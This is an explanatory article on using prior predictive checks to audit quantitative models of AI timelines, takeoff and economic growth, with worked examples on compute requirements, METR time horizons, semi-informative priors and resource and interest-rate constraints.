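# Prior predictive checks for quantitative models of AI timelines and takeoff

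## How timeline, takeoff and growth models turn guesses into forecasts

Quantitative models of AI timelines are sets of equations that forecast when AI will be able to do nearly all human cognitive work, a milestone usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Takeoff models forecast how fast AI will improve after that, and growth models forecast how it will affect economic growth. All of these models need numbers that nobody knows, such as how much computation it takes to train an AGI, so modelers guess them and express the guesses as probability distributions. In a prior predictive check, modelers run the model on these guesses before fitting it to any data, then look for forecasts that are impossible or have already proved wrong.

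Forecasters build such models partly because asking experts works badly. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. With a model, forecasters can at least see which assumption changes the date. Forecast dates do change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed its development. In August, the most bullish of them had given even odds of that happening before 2029.

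### Four quantities

Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so forecasters multiply the number of operations by the gains from algorithms and call the product effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI in which effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from more computation and 3.0 from better algorithms.

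A time horizon measures what an AI can do by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, times human experts on software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the AI usually finishes much sooner than the humans, who are closer to new hires than to people who already know the project.

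Takeoff is the period between AI that automates a large part of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. It might last months or decades. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, run with the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after coding was fully automated.

Gross world product is the total annual output of the world economy, a little over $100 trillion. At 3% growth, near the recent norm, it doubles in about 23 years. Economists who write about AI often speak of explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, which would double output in under three years.

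### From a guess to a distribution

One input to the AI Futures Project's current model is how much AI already speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, favour this measure for predicting when AI will take over coding. Estimates conflict. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 times in an internal survey, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo weighed this evidence and settled on a median of 2. Estimates of a model's inputs can also come from a crowd. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares a timeline model's inputs with forecasts from a 2022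 tournament with 169 participants.

A single best guess hides how far apart the evidence is, so forecasters state a range. In an 80% interval, the forecaster sees one chance in ten that the true value lies below the lower end and one in ten that it lies above the upper end. The computer needs a complete distribution, though, with a probability for every value in between and beyond. For quantities that cannot be negative, and about which people tend to be wrong by a factor and not by a fixed amount, a common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the ordinary bell curve. Two numbers fix it. For an 80% interval from *a* to *b*:

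- median = √(*a* × *b*)
- standard deviation of the logarithm, σ = ln(*b* ÷ *a*) ÷ 2.56

The 2.56 is there because the middle 80% of a bell curve spans 1.28 standard deviations on each side.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. She gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th percentile of around 40. A lognormal fits these three numbers very well, because the square root of 15 × 40 is 24.5, almost exactly the stated median. The 20th and 80th percentiles bound a 60% interval, so σ is the natural log of their ratio divided by 1.68, or 0.58. The resulting 80% interval runs from about 12 hours to 52. The curve puts a 1% chance below 6 hours and a 1% chance above 95, so the 99th percentile is about four times as far from the median as the 1st. Cotra did not state the 95-hour figure,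 which follows from the choice of a lognormal.

### From a distribution to a forecast curve

The next step is Monte Carlo simulation, which means picking input values at random, running the model, and repeating this thousands of times. Each set of values, together with the future the model computes from it, is called a draw.

In a toy model, AGI might need between two and eight more tenfold increases in effective compute, while effective compute gains between half a tenfold increase (a factor of 3.2) and one full tenfold increase each year. Both ranges are 80% intervals invented for this example, and both inputs are lognormal. Dividing the number of increases needed by the number gained each year gives the wait in years. One random draw might be four increases at 0.8 a year, which gives a wait of five years, and the next might be nine at 0.5 a year, which gives eighteen. After 10,000 draws,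 the share in which AGI has arrived by each year forms the forecast curve. That share is 4% after two years, 42% after five, 83% after ten and 98% after twenty. The median wait is 5.7 years, and the 80% interval is 2.6 to 12.3 years.

With 10,000 draws, sampling error shifts the 42% by about half a percentage point. More draws would shrink that error but wouldn't improve the guesses. The method accounts for what Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, calls parameter uncertainty, doubt about the numerical values of the inputs, but not for mistakes in the equations. The choice of equation can matter as much. Kokotajlo replaced a superexponential trend in time horizons, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, with an exponential one. With the other inputs unchanged, the date for full coding automation moved five years later, to 2034.

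Published forecasts often adjust a model's output by judgment, so anyone checking the model has to know whether they are looking at the original output or the adjusted forecast. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model gave a median date of late 2030 for full coding automation and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland then moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and moved the 90th percentile to 2085.

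### Long tails and linked inputs

Few published models have only two uncertain inputs. Astral Codex Ten treats the growth of effective compute alone as the product of four factors: spending on AI, the computation that a dollar buys, the length of training runs, and algorithmic progress. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that each factor's total growth over some period will be between a third of and three times their median estimate. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 80% interval for the product runs from a ninth of its median to nine times its median. Four threefold errors in the same direction would instead put the product off by a multiple of 81. One draw in a hundred exceeds the median more than sevenfold for a single factor and more than fiftyfold for the product, and the product's mean is over four times its median.

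Differences in growth rates also compound over time. Astral Codex Ten reports 3.6-fold annual growth as the expectation in two early models. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would give a result about three times as large after one year and about 230 times as large after five. A model can therefore produce very strange futures even when each input looks moderate.

The factor of nine depends on the inputs being independent, and real inputs often move together. An investment boom raises spending on chips and also pays for more researchers, who find better algorithms. If each pair of the four inputs has a correlation of 0.5 (on a scale where 0 means no linear link and 1 means a perfect one), the 80% interval widens to a factor of 32 in either direction. Independent draws would then make the forecast far too narrow. When a high value of one input usually comes with a low value of another, independent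 draws make the forecast too wide. Independent draws also produce combinations that make no sense, such as a collapse in AI investment alongside record growth in the number of AI researchers.

The AI Futures Project builds some of these links in. Its forecasters specified that draws in which AI improves quickly at coding should tend to be draws in which it also improves quickly at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Some other inputs strengthen the effects of automation both early and late. As a result, about 17% of all draws had a feedback loop from research taste at least as strong as in the group's earlier, more aggressive model, but among draws that reached superhuman coding in 2027 the share was 35%. Shuffling the inputs independently would weaken that connection between early arrival and fast takeoff. (Kokotajlo was not sure that the connection is real.)

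Measurement errors can also be correlated. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) drops METR's assumption that the human completion time for each task is known exactly. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. An error that pushes all the horizons the same way barely changes the slope of the trend. A modeller who gave each horizon its own independent error of that size would get a much less certain slope.

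### Four families of models

Compute-requirement models compare the effective compute needed to train an AGI with the effective compute that developers will have. The best known is Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain and evolution. The other inputs are trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms, and the output is a probability of AGI by each year. Spending and chip prices have a measurable history, but nobody can measure the requirement before an AGI exists. The estimate of algorithmic progress was partly based on measurement. Cotra started from a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance had halved about every 16 months, then adjusted the rate by judgment and entered it as a single value instead of a distribution. The Direct Approach, a later model of this kind, replaces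 the biological comparisons with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and performance.

Task-length extrapolations extend METR's trend to estimate when AI will reach a milestone. They calculate the date from the present time horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon at which AI would count as having reached the milestone. METR's data supply the first two. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, with a possible speedup from 2024. The threshold is a rough guess. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough to automate coding, or whether the horizon would need to be a hundred years.

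In models of AI speeding up AI research, better AI does more of the research, which produces better AI. Modellers supply the number of human researchers, the computation available for experiments, the share of the work that AI can do, and the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. They get a path of AI ability over time, and from it both arrival dates and the length of takeoff. Headcounts and computing budgets can in principle be measured, but how much AI help speeds up research is disputed, and how fast research would go without any humans is pure conjecture. Some of these models borrow methods from other families. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model used the biological-anchors method for its compute requirement and added the feedback, while the first AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to set the point at which coding is fully automatic.

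In Epoch AI's economic growth model, GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), investment pays for computation, computation yields AI that takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The user sets the economic and technical assumptions, and the model calculates the path of output, investment and automation. Ordinary economic statistics can inform some of the settings, but the effective compute needed to automate all tasks is again a guess, made by the same method as in the biological-anchors report. Epoch AI describes the results as forecasts conditional on the settings, not its own predictions, and considers the model more useful for qualitative patterns than for exact figures.

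### What rests on data

The AI Futures Project states that only some of the values in its model rest on empirical data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Readers who disagree can enter their own values on the model's website. By August 2026, its forecasters had three ways of estimating when coding would be fully automated: from the speedup of programmers, from company revenue and from time horizons. Each forecaster combined the three estimates using weights chosen by judgment.

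The measured inputs are also uncertain. As the AI Futures Project points out, calculating effective compute requires a definition of "equal ability" to determine how much computation an algorithm saves, so the figure depends on the test used. METR's 12-hour estimate for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to separate the best models. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

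The time-horizon scale itself is open to argument. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 3.3 doublings in a task-length model.

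## What a prior predictive check is

In a prior predictive check, a modeller uses knowledge about outcomes to test guesses about a model's inputs. A guess about the compute needed to train AGI is hard to judge directly, because nobody has seen an AGI trained. The outcomes the model predicts from that guess are easier to judge, because AGI has not arrived yet and next year's largest training run will almost certainly not cost more than the world economy produces.

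### Definition and recipe

Statisticians write θ for the inputs of a model and *y* for what it predicts, which can be a date, a path of spending or a whole dataset. The prior distribution, p(θ), holds the modeller's probabilities for the inputs before fitting. The term p(*y* | θ) is the probability of each outcome if the inputs have the particular values θ. Averaging over all possible inputs, each weighted by its prior probability, gives the prior predictive distribution:

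p(*y*) = ∫ p(*y* | θ) p(θ) dθ

Modellers rarely solve the integral. They sample from it:

1. Draw a value for every input from p(θ).
2. Run the model with those values and record the outcome.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. Count the outcomes that are impossible, or that conflict with what people already know.

The first three steps are ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, so only the fourth is new.

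*Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter of the guide to the popular statistical programming language Stan, has an example about football. Each team has a scoring rate, and a modeller who wants the prior to have little influence on the estimates gives the rates a very wide prior that a textbook recommends. The guide lists 20 simulated results for a match between two teams. Two real teams rarely score ten goals between them, but the winning margin is over 100 goals in 19 of the simulated results, and in one of those it is 29,889.

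The modeller could have caught this mistake by looking at the prior, since a team's scoring rate is its expected number of goals. With many inputs, that no longer works. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) simulated sets of 100 yes-or-no outcomes from a regression with 2, 4 or 15 predictors. Every predictor's coefficient had the same mild prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two predictors, the share of yes answers varied widely between datasets. With 15, most datasets were close to all yes or all no. Together, the 15 mild priors implied a strong prior on the outcomes, which nobody would have seen by reading them one at a time. AI forecasting models with a dozen guessed inputs can have the same problem.

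### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described an early version of this check in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. His "device of imaginary results" helps people who think something is very improbable but can't say how improbable. It asks them to react to made-up data, which people often find easier than stating a tiny probability. *I need help*, a forum post about the device, uses the example of a Mr Smith who may be able to guess hidden numbers by extrasensory perception. If the numbers run from 1 to 10 and a true psychic never misses, each correct guess multiplies the odds in Mr Smith's favour by ten. Someone who would need six correct guesses in a row to reach even odds must have started at about one in a million.

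Thirty years later George Box gave predictions a formal place in the criticism of models. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he split a model into two factors:

p(*y*, θ) = p(*y*) × p(θ | *y*)

The second factor is the posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities of the inputs given the data. Box used it for estimation. He used the first factor, the prior predictive distribution, to decide whether the model was worth estimating.

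*Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) describes a test that calculates how often the model would produce data at least as improbable as the real data. If it almost never would, any estimate of the inputs comes from a model of doubtful relevance. In the paper's worked example, ten measurements average 4.2, while the prior for the mean is centered on 2. The model still passes, because that prior is so vague that it has only a tenth of the weight of one measurement, and a gap of that size would appear in about a third of the datasets simulated from the model. A vague prior therefore makes Box's test easy to pass, even though vagueness was the problem in the football example.

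AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school, recommends Box's test to program managers who must accept or reject new systems. A badly chosen prior can guarantee acceptance whatever the trial results, and the test can show that the prior conflicts with those results.

Box compared predictions with observed data. Modellers now often run the check before they look at the data, and compare the simulations with general knowledge of the subject. For this use, Stan's guide cites Jonah Gabry and colleagues, who applied the check to a model of air pollution in 2019. In 2020, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues listed it among the steps to take before fitting. They say it lets modellers improve a model without using the same data both to choose the prior and to fit the model, and that experts can often judge measurable quantities more easily than a model's hidden inputs. They suggest that modellers, where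 possible, first decide which outcomes are reasonable and then derive a joint prior for the inputs. No one seems to have published an audit of AI forecasting models under the name "prior predictive check".

### Influenza at a boarding school

Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan*, ran a prior predictive check on a model of an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school in January 1978, when 512 of the 763 boys fell ill within two weeks. In the model, boys move from susceptible to infected to recovered. The researchers gave broad priors to three inputs, which set how fast the infection spreads, how fast boys recover, and how much the daily count of boys in bed scatters around the model's prediction.

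The researchers then simulated 1,000 epidemics. Most were roughly the right size, though some spread through the whole school and others soon died out. In a few simulations, more boys were ill in bed than the school had pupils. The equations for the spread of infection capped the number of cases at 763, but the part of the model that adds scatter to the daily counts had no upper limit. This would have been hard to notice from the priors alone.

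They kept the model anyway. They wrote that their priors were probably too wide, but that this is usually acceptable if the data are informative enough, and they had a daily count for each of 14 days. They warned that priors need more care when the model is complicated and the data are sparse.

The fitted estimates for the school were 3.2 infections per patient and a recovery time of 1.8 days, whereas someone with influenza typically infects one or two others and recovers in about a week. If the researchers had responded to the impossible simulations by narrowing their priors to the usual range for influenza, they would have nearly ruled out the values that the data later supported.

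### A forecast built on guesses

AI forecasters usually have no data comparable to the boarding school outbreak to fit their models to. If every input to a timeline model is a guess, the published forecast curve is itself a prior predictive distribution for a single outcome, the date of AGI. With no data to rule them out, absurd draws like those that were harmless in the outbreak example stay in the forecast and count towards its probabilities.

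This also means the check takes little extra work, because the forecaster has already run the simulation. Besides an arrival date, every draw has consequences for the past, for next year and for the cost of training runs. The forecaster only has to read these other outputs.

It isn't obvious that such a distribution describes anything real. Richard Artner, writing to the statistician Andrew Gelman, imagined a bag of three dice with a 1 on one, two and three of their faces respectively. Someone draws one die and keeps rolling it. The prior predictive chance of a 1 on any given roll is a third, but the chosen die may well show a 1 on a sixth of its rolls, or on half of them. Artner therefore saw little use in checking a model by its prior predictive distribution. In *Answering two questions* (2024), Gelman replied by taking the predictions literally, as descriptions of what one might see if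 the model were true and one went back, drew a die again and rolled it.

For AI timelines, Artner is right that the prior predictive distribution doesn't describe how the world works. There will be only one future, and most of a forecast's spread comes from not knowing the correct parameter values, so the spread doesn't have to match any observed frequency. But a forecaster can still object to a result that no parameter values in the prior should be able to produce.

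### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs about 100,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, but is very unsure. They give the base-10 logarithm of that multiple a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 4. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a draw of 5 means a wait of five years. The median wait is 5.0 years and the 90th percentile is 10.1, which would look unremarkable as a forecast curve.

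A negative draw means that AGI needs less effective compute than today's largest training run already uses, so the model puts AGI's arrival in the past. Zero is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean of the normal distribution, so 10.6% of draws are negative. About 2.3% of draws put AGI more than three years ago. The model's waiting times would still be wrong if today's hardware were already sufficient and nobody had found the right method, because compute would then not be the only obstacle.

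Removing these draws moves the median only from 5.0 to 5.5 years, but it cuts the chance of AGI by the end of the first year from 15.9% to 5.9%. Two thirds of the original 15.9% came from draws in which AGI should already exist.

The spending output looks worse. Let the largest run cost $3 billion today and 2.5 times as much each year, and hold world product at $120 trillion for simplicity. After *t* years the largest run costs:

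$3 billion × 2.5^*t*

That reaches 1% of world product, or $1.2 trillion, after 6.5 years. About 39% of the remaining draws have a longer wait, so they need a run that costs more than 1% of annual world product. If world product grows at 3% a year, the share of draws is still 37%. A run at 1% might be affordable for a technology this valuable, but in 5.6% of the remaining draws the run costs more than all of today's world product.

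The check shows that the model is missing a mechanism to slow spending growth as the bills rise. If spending stopped rising at 1% of world product, effective compute would grow fourfold a year from then on instead of tenfold. The median would stay at 5.5 years, but the 90th percentile of the remaining draws would move from 10.4 to 12.9. Discarding the expensive draws instead would bring the median forward to 3.8 years, which is the wrong direction, because a training run that nobody can pay for should delay AGI.

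The same prior for the requirement can look reasonable in one model and extreme in another. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) make the general argument, in *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, that a prior has to be judged together with the rest of its model. If effective compute grew by only half an order of magnitude each year, with costs still rising 2.5-fold, the share of remaining draws over the 1% line would be 75% instead of 39%, even though the forecaster's prior for AGI's compute requirement had not changed.

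### Related tests

In a prior pushforward check, the modeller also draws inputs from the prior but looks only at quantities that follow directly from them, without simulating observations. In the influenza model, infections per patient equal the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate, so the modeller can compute their distribution from the drawn rates alone. Checking the count of boys in bed does require simulated observations. Grinsztajn and colleagues call both comparisons prior predictive checks. In the invented forecast, the inputs determine the arrival date exactly, so the two checks are the same.

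In a posterior predictive check, the modeller simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. In one example from Stan's guide, the modeller fits a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean, to counts whose variance is much larger than their mean. The simulated datasets have about the right average, but none has as much spread as the real one. The guide treats a prior predictive check as the special case with no data. Removing draws that put AGI in the past is already a small step from prior to posterior, because it revises the inputs in light of one observation, that AGI has not yet arrived.

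Sensitivity analysis measures how much the forecast changes when an assumption changes. For example, when Kokotajlo switched from a superexponential to an exponential trend, the forecast for full coding automation moved five years later. This kind of analysis shows which assumptions matter, but the resulting forecasts can all be absurd. Its findings also depend on which output the forecaster looks at. In the invented example, halving the standard deviation leaves the median at exactly 5.0 years but reduces the share of draws with AGI in the past from 10.6% to 0.6%. Someone who looked only at the median would conclude that the standard deviation is unimportant.

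In a backtest, the forecaster gives the model only what people knew at an earlier date and compares its forecasts with what followed. This is a harder test in one respect, because it checks the forecasts against real events. But it is difficult to run fairly when the inputs are guesses, because a forecaster who knows what happened can't easily guess as if they didn't. It also covers only past years. The invented model could have predicted the last five years of compute growth perfectly and still imply a $29 trillion training run ten years from now.

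Calibration scores require many forecasts with known results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. The first AGI will arrive only once, so modellers have to score a timeline model on smaller predictions, such as next year's benchmark results or chip spending. No one should expect a prior predictive distribution to be as well calibrated as a fitted model, either. As Stan's guide points out, a modeller could achieve that only by guessing the fitted result in advance and writing it into the prior.

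### Two kinds of failure

A model can put too much probability on outcomes that cannot happen. The football scores, the boys missing from the school register and AGI in the past are all examples, and a modeller can find such failures as soon as the model is finished. The share of bad draws to tolerate depends on the outcome.

A model can also put too little probability on what then happens. The invented forecast is very likely to fail this way because its growth rates are single numbers. It predicts that next year's largest run will cost exactly $7.5 billion and that effective compute will be exactly ten times today's, and it gives any other result a probability of zero. A forecaster who noticed this might give the growth of effective compute an 80% interval from 8-fold to 12.5-fold. If effective compute then grew fivefold, the model would have given growth that slow a chance of about 1 in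 30,000, and Box's test would cast serious doubt on the model. The forecaster needs an observation to find a failure like this, which may mean waiting a year, but sometimes the observation already exists and nobody has compared the model with it.

A model can fail in both ways at once. In this one, the requirement is too loose and the growth rates are too tight. A repair can also reduce one failure but worsen the other. Halving the standard deviation of the requirement nearly eliminates draws with AGI in the past. Among the other draws, it cuts the share over the 1% spending line from 39% to 22%, but it also makes long waits almost impossible, lowering the chance that AGI takes more than eleven years from 7.5% to 0.14%.

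## Which outcomes should count as implausible

An implausibility constraint needs both a condition on outcomes and a maximum share of draws that may violate it. That share should depend on how unlikely the modeller thinks a violation is. A modeller who thinks there is a 1% chance that a training run will ever cost a quarter of world output can accept such a run in 1% of draws, but 20% would be inconsistent with that belief. The table ranks five kinds of constraint, strongest first.

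| Constraint | Test for each draw | Tolerated share of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical sense | Every output is a finite, defined number until the forecast period ends | None |
| Observed facts | AGI arrives after today, and past values match the record within measurement error | None in the final forecast; 5% before filtering, for a prior written today |
| Physical and resource limits | No training run needs more chips or electricity than the world could supply by that date, or costs over a quarter of gross world product | 1% |
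| Economic consistency | People would choose the saving, investment and interest rates in the draw | 10% |
| Expert judgement | Nothing happens that specialists find too strange, such as explosive growth | No fixed share; report it and find the cause |

The percentages are rules of thumb, and modellers should replace them with their own probability that the constraint is wrong. They should also count violations separately among the draws behind the headline figure, because in the invented forecast a small share of draws that violated constraints accounted for most of the probability of AGI within a year.

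The first constraint needs checking because superexponential growth can easily break it. Suppose an AI's time horizon takes six months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite at five years and the formula is undefined after that. Statistical software often skips undefined values when it computes a median. This drops the fastest draws, so the forecast moves later without any warning.

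Ending each draw at the milestone avoids the error message, but the curve may still be a poor guide. In this example, the first ten doublings take 39 months, while doublings 21 to 30 take less than five months in total. Near the end, making the milestone a thousand times harder barely delays it.

### What 70 years without AGI rule out

Tom Davidson wrote a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy on what he calls semi-informative priors. He considers what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort went into AI and whether AGI had arrived.

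Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that something will happen on the next trial. The rule initially treats every possible success rate as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). If each year of research from 1956 is a trial, the chance of AGI in the first year is 50%. The chance of failure in all of the first ten years is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11, so the chance of AGI by the end of 1965 is 91%.

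We can reject this without knowing anything about AI, because ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The rule also fits the historical record poorly, since it gives a 1 in 71 chance that AGI would not arrive in the 70 years from 1956 to 2025.

Davidson's remedy is to make the first-trial probability an input. If it is 1/*N*, and the modeller keeps Laplace's assumption about how strongly each failure counts, the chance of AGI within the first *n* years is:

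*n* ÷ (*N* − 1 + *n*)

| First-trial probability | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 100 years | No AGI from 1956 to 2025 | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 99% | 1.4% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 50% | 59% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 25% | 81% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 9% | 93% | 1.5% |

He then worked backwards from outcomes like these to the prior. Scientific fields have often reached ambitious goals, taking a median of 75 years in his 11 examples, so he used a 25% chance of AGI within a century as a conservative estimate. That gives a prior of 1/300. An optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years gives 1/50.

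He set an upper limit on the first-trial probability by imagining the same prior applied to other technologies. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society, and he expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. To avoid predicting more, he put the first-trial probability below 1/100.

Another test started from a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures up to 2020 would raise that 20% to 67%, which Davidson found implausible. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all his arguments for it fairly weak. Anyone choosing the prior today also risks counting the same evidence twice, because they know that AGI hasn't arrived and may lower the first-trial probability for that reason.

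Checking implied outcomes can also catch simple mistakes. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would imply a 29% chance of AGI in the first decade.

A common objection is that "the first trial" has no clear meaning. Under Laplace's rule, the 91% becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows the same problem for a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. The chance of another quiet decade is 67% if the decade counts as one trial and 52% if it counts as ten. Sevilla and Erdil propose instead that, after *T* years without an event, the chance of none in the next *t* years is 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*T*). This answer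 doesn't depend on the unit of time, but after one failed year of AI research the formula would still give a 91% chance of AGI in the next ten. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Davidson handles the choice of time unit by first fixing an outcome, such as a 10% chance within 20 years, and then deriving the first-trial probability for whatever trial length he uses. This doesn't answer critics who reject modelling invention as repeated trials. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light, because they lacked nearly everything it depends on. A constant chance per year from some starting year doesn't fit such an invention.

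Davidson replies that models with several required steps start with a much lower chance of AGI, but come within a factor of two of his model's after 20 to 50 years, because nobody knows how many steps remain. That is a fair defence of the prior's shape, but it leaves open what to count as effort. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% if trials are calendar years, 8% if they are increases in total research work, and 15% if they are increases in training compute. Checking outcomes helped him set the prior within each definition, but not choose between definitions.

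The average over his definitions was 8.0%. Adding the fact that AGI did not arrive by 2025 lowers it to 4.6%. (The framework deliberately ignores everything AI systems can do, so neither number is a current forecast.)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, about 19% of draws from Davidson's prior put AGI before 2026. The prior describes what was reasonable to believe in 1956, so these draws aren't a fault in it. A modeller who writes down a compute requirement in 2026 already knows that AGI hasn't arrived, so their prior should produce few such draws even before filtering.

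### Electricity, chips and money

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Resource limits, such as electricity supply, apply to physical compute, so modellers have to separate the two factors before checking a draw against those limits. A draw that requires 10^36 effective operations may be feasible if better algorithms supply most of the gain.

The world generates a little over 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 10^20 joules. Counting the energy used for cooling and networking, a current AI chip performs roughly half a trillion useful operations per joule. A year of the world's electricity would therefore power about 5 × 10^31 operations, hundreds of millions of times the number used to train GPT-3.

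The supply of chips limits the computation available to a single model well before the supply of electricity does. Manufacturers make on the order of ten million large AI chips a year in 2026, each capable of about 10^15 useful operations a second. If one developer bought the whole year's output and ran it for a year on a single model, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations and use less than 1% of the world's electricity.

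Whether a training run is implausibly large depends on its date. A new chip factory takes years to build, so existing plants and those under construction largely fix next year's supply. A draw with a training run of 10^31 physical operations in 2027 is therefore nearly impossible. By 2040 the same run might be ordinary. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, the run would take less than 0.2% of today's electricity supply. A single ceiling for all years would be too loose at the start of the forecast or too tight at the end.

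Limits on spending are softer, because people can decide to spend more. The large American cloud companies are spending more than $600 billion on capital equipment in 2026, or about half a percent of gross world product, mostly for AI. That money pays for data centres that last for years and mainly serve customers. A single training run at 1% of gross world product would cost about twice as much as all of that equipment.

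Such a run would be extraordinary, though Britain spent around 7% of its national income on railways at the peak of the 1840s boom. It might be acceptable for one draw in ten to exceed the 1% line, but in the invented forecast 39% did. The table's limit of a quarter of world product is much firmer, because that is roughly what the whole world invests in everything, including houses and roads.

### Interest rates and the people who pay them

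A draw can respect all these limits and still depend on people behaving in ways they never would. If investment rises to 60% of output, someone has to save that much, and few people would choose to when they expect to be many times richer in a decade. Economists express this with the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*

Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow now, and interest rates rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

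If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, 2% growth corresponds to a real interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth corresponds to a rate of 31%. A draw that combines 30% growth with an interest rate fixed at 3% therefore needs an explanation. At that rate, nearly everyone would want to borrow and hardly anyone would finance the investment behind the growth.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the rule to AI timelines in a forum post that they later developed into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They argue that long-term real interest rates would already be high if investors expected AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction soon. Expecting extinction would raise rates because people would have no reason to save for a future that nobody will see.

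They tested this with annual probabilities of transformative AI based on Cotra's 2022 forecast: 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% after that. When such AI arrives in their model, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. The model's 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

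A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. Money paid out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to an investor who by then is either dead or very rich. The annual probabilities imply a 63% chance of one or the other, so investors should pay only about 37% of the normal price for a 30-year bond. Spread over 30 years, that discount adds 3.3 percentage points to the annual return, compared with 3.1 in the model. Because the money is worth little in either case, the model's rate depends little on whether AI is dangerous. Moving the chance of extinction from 0 to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

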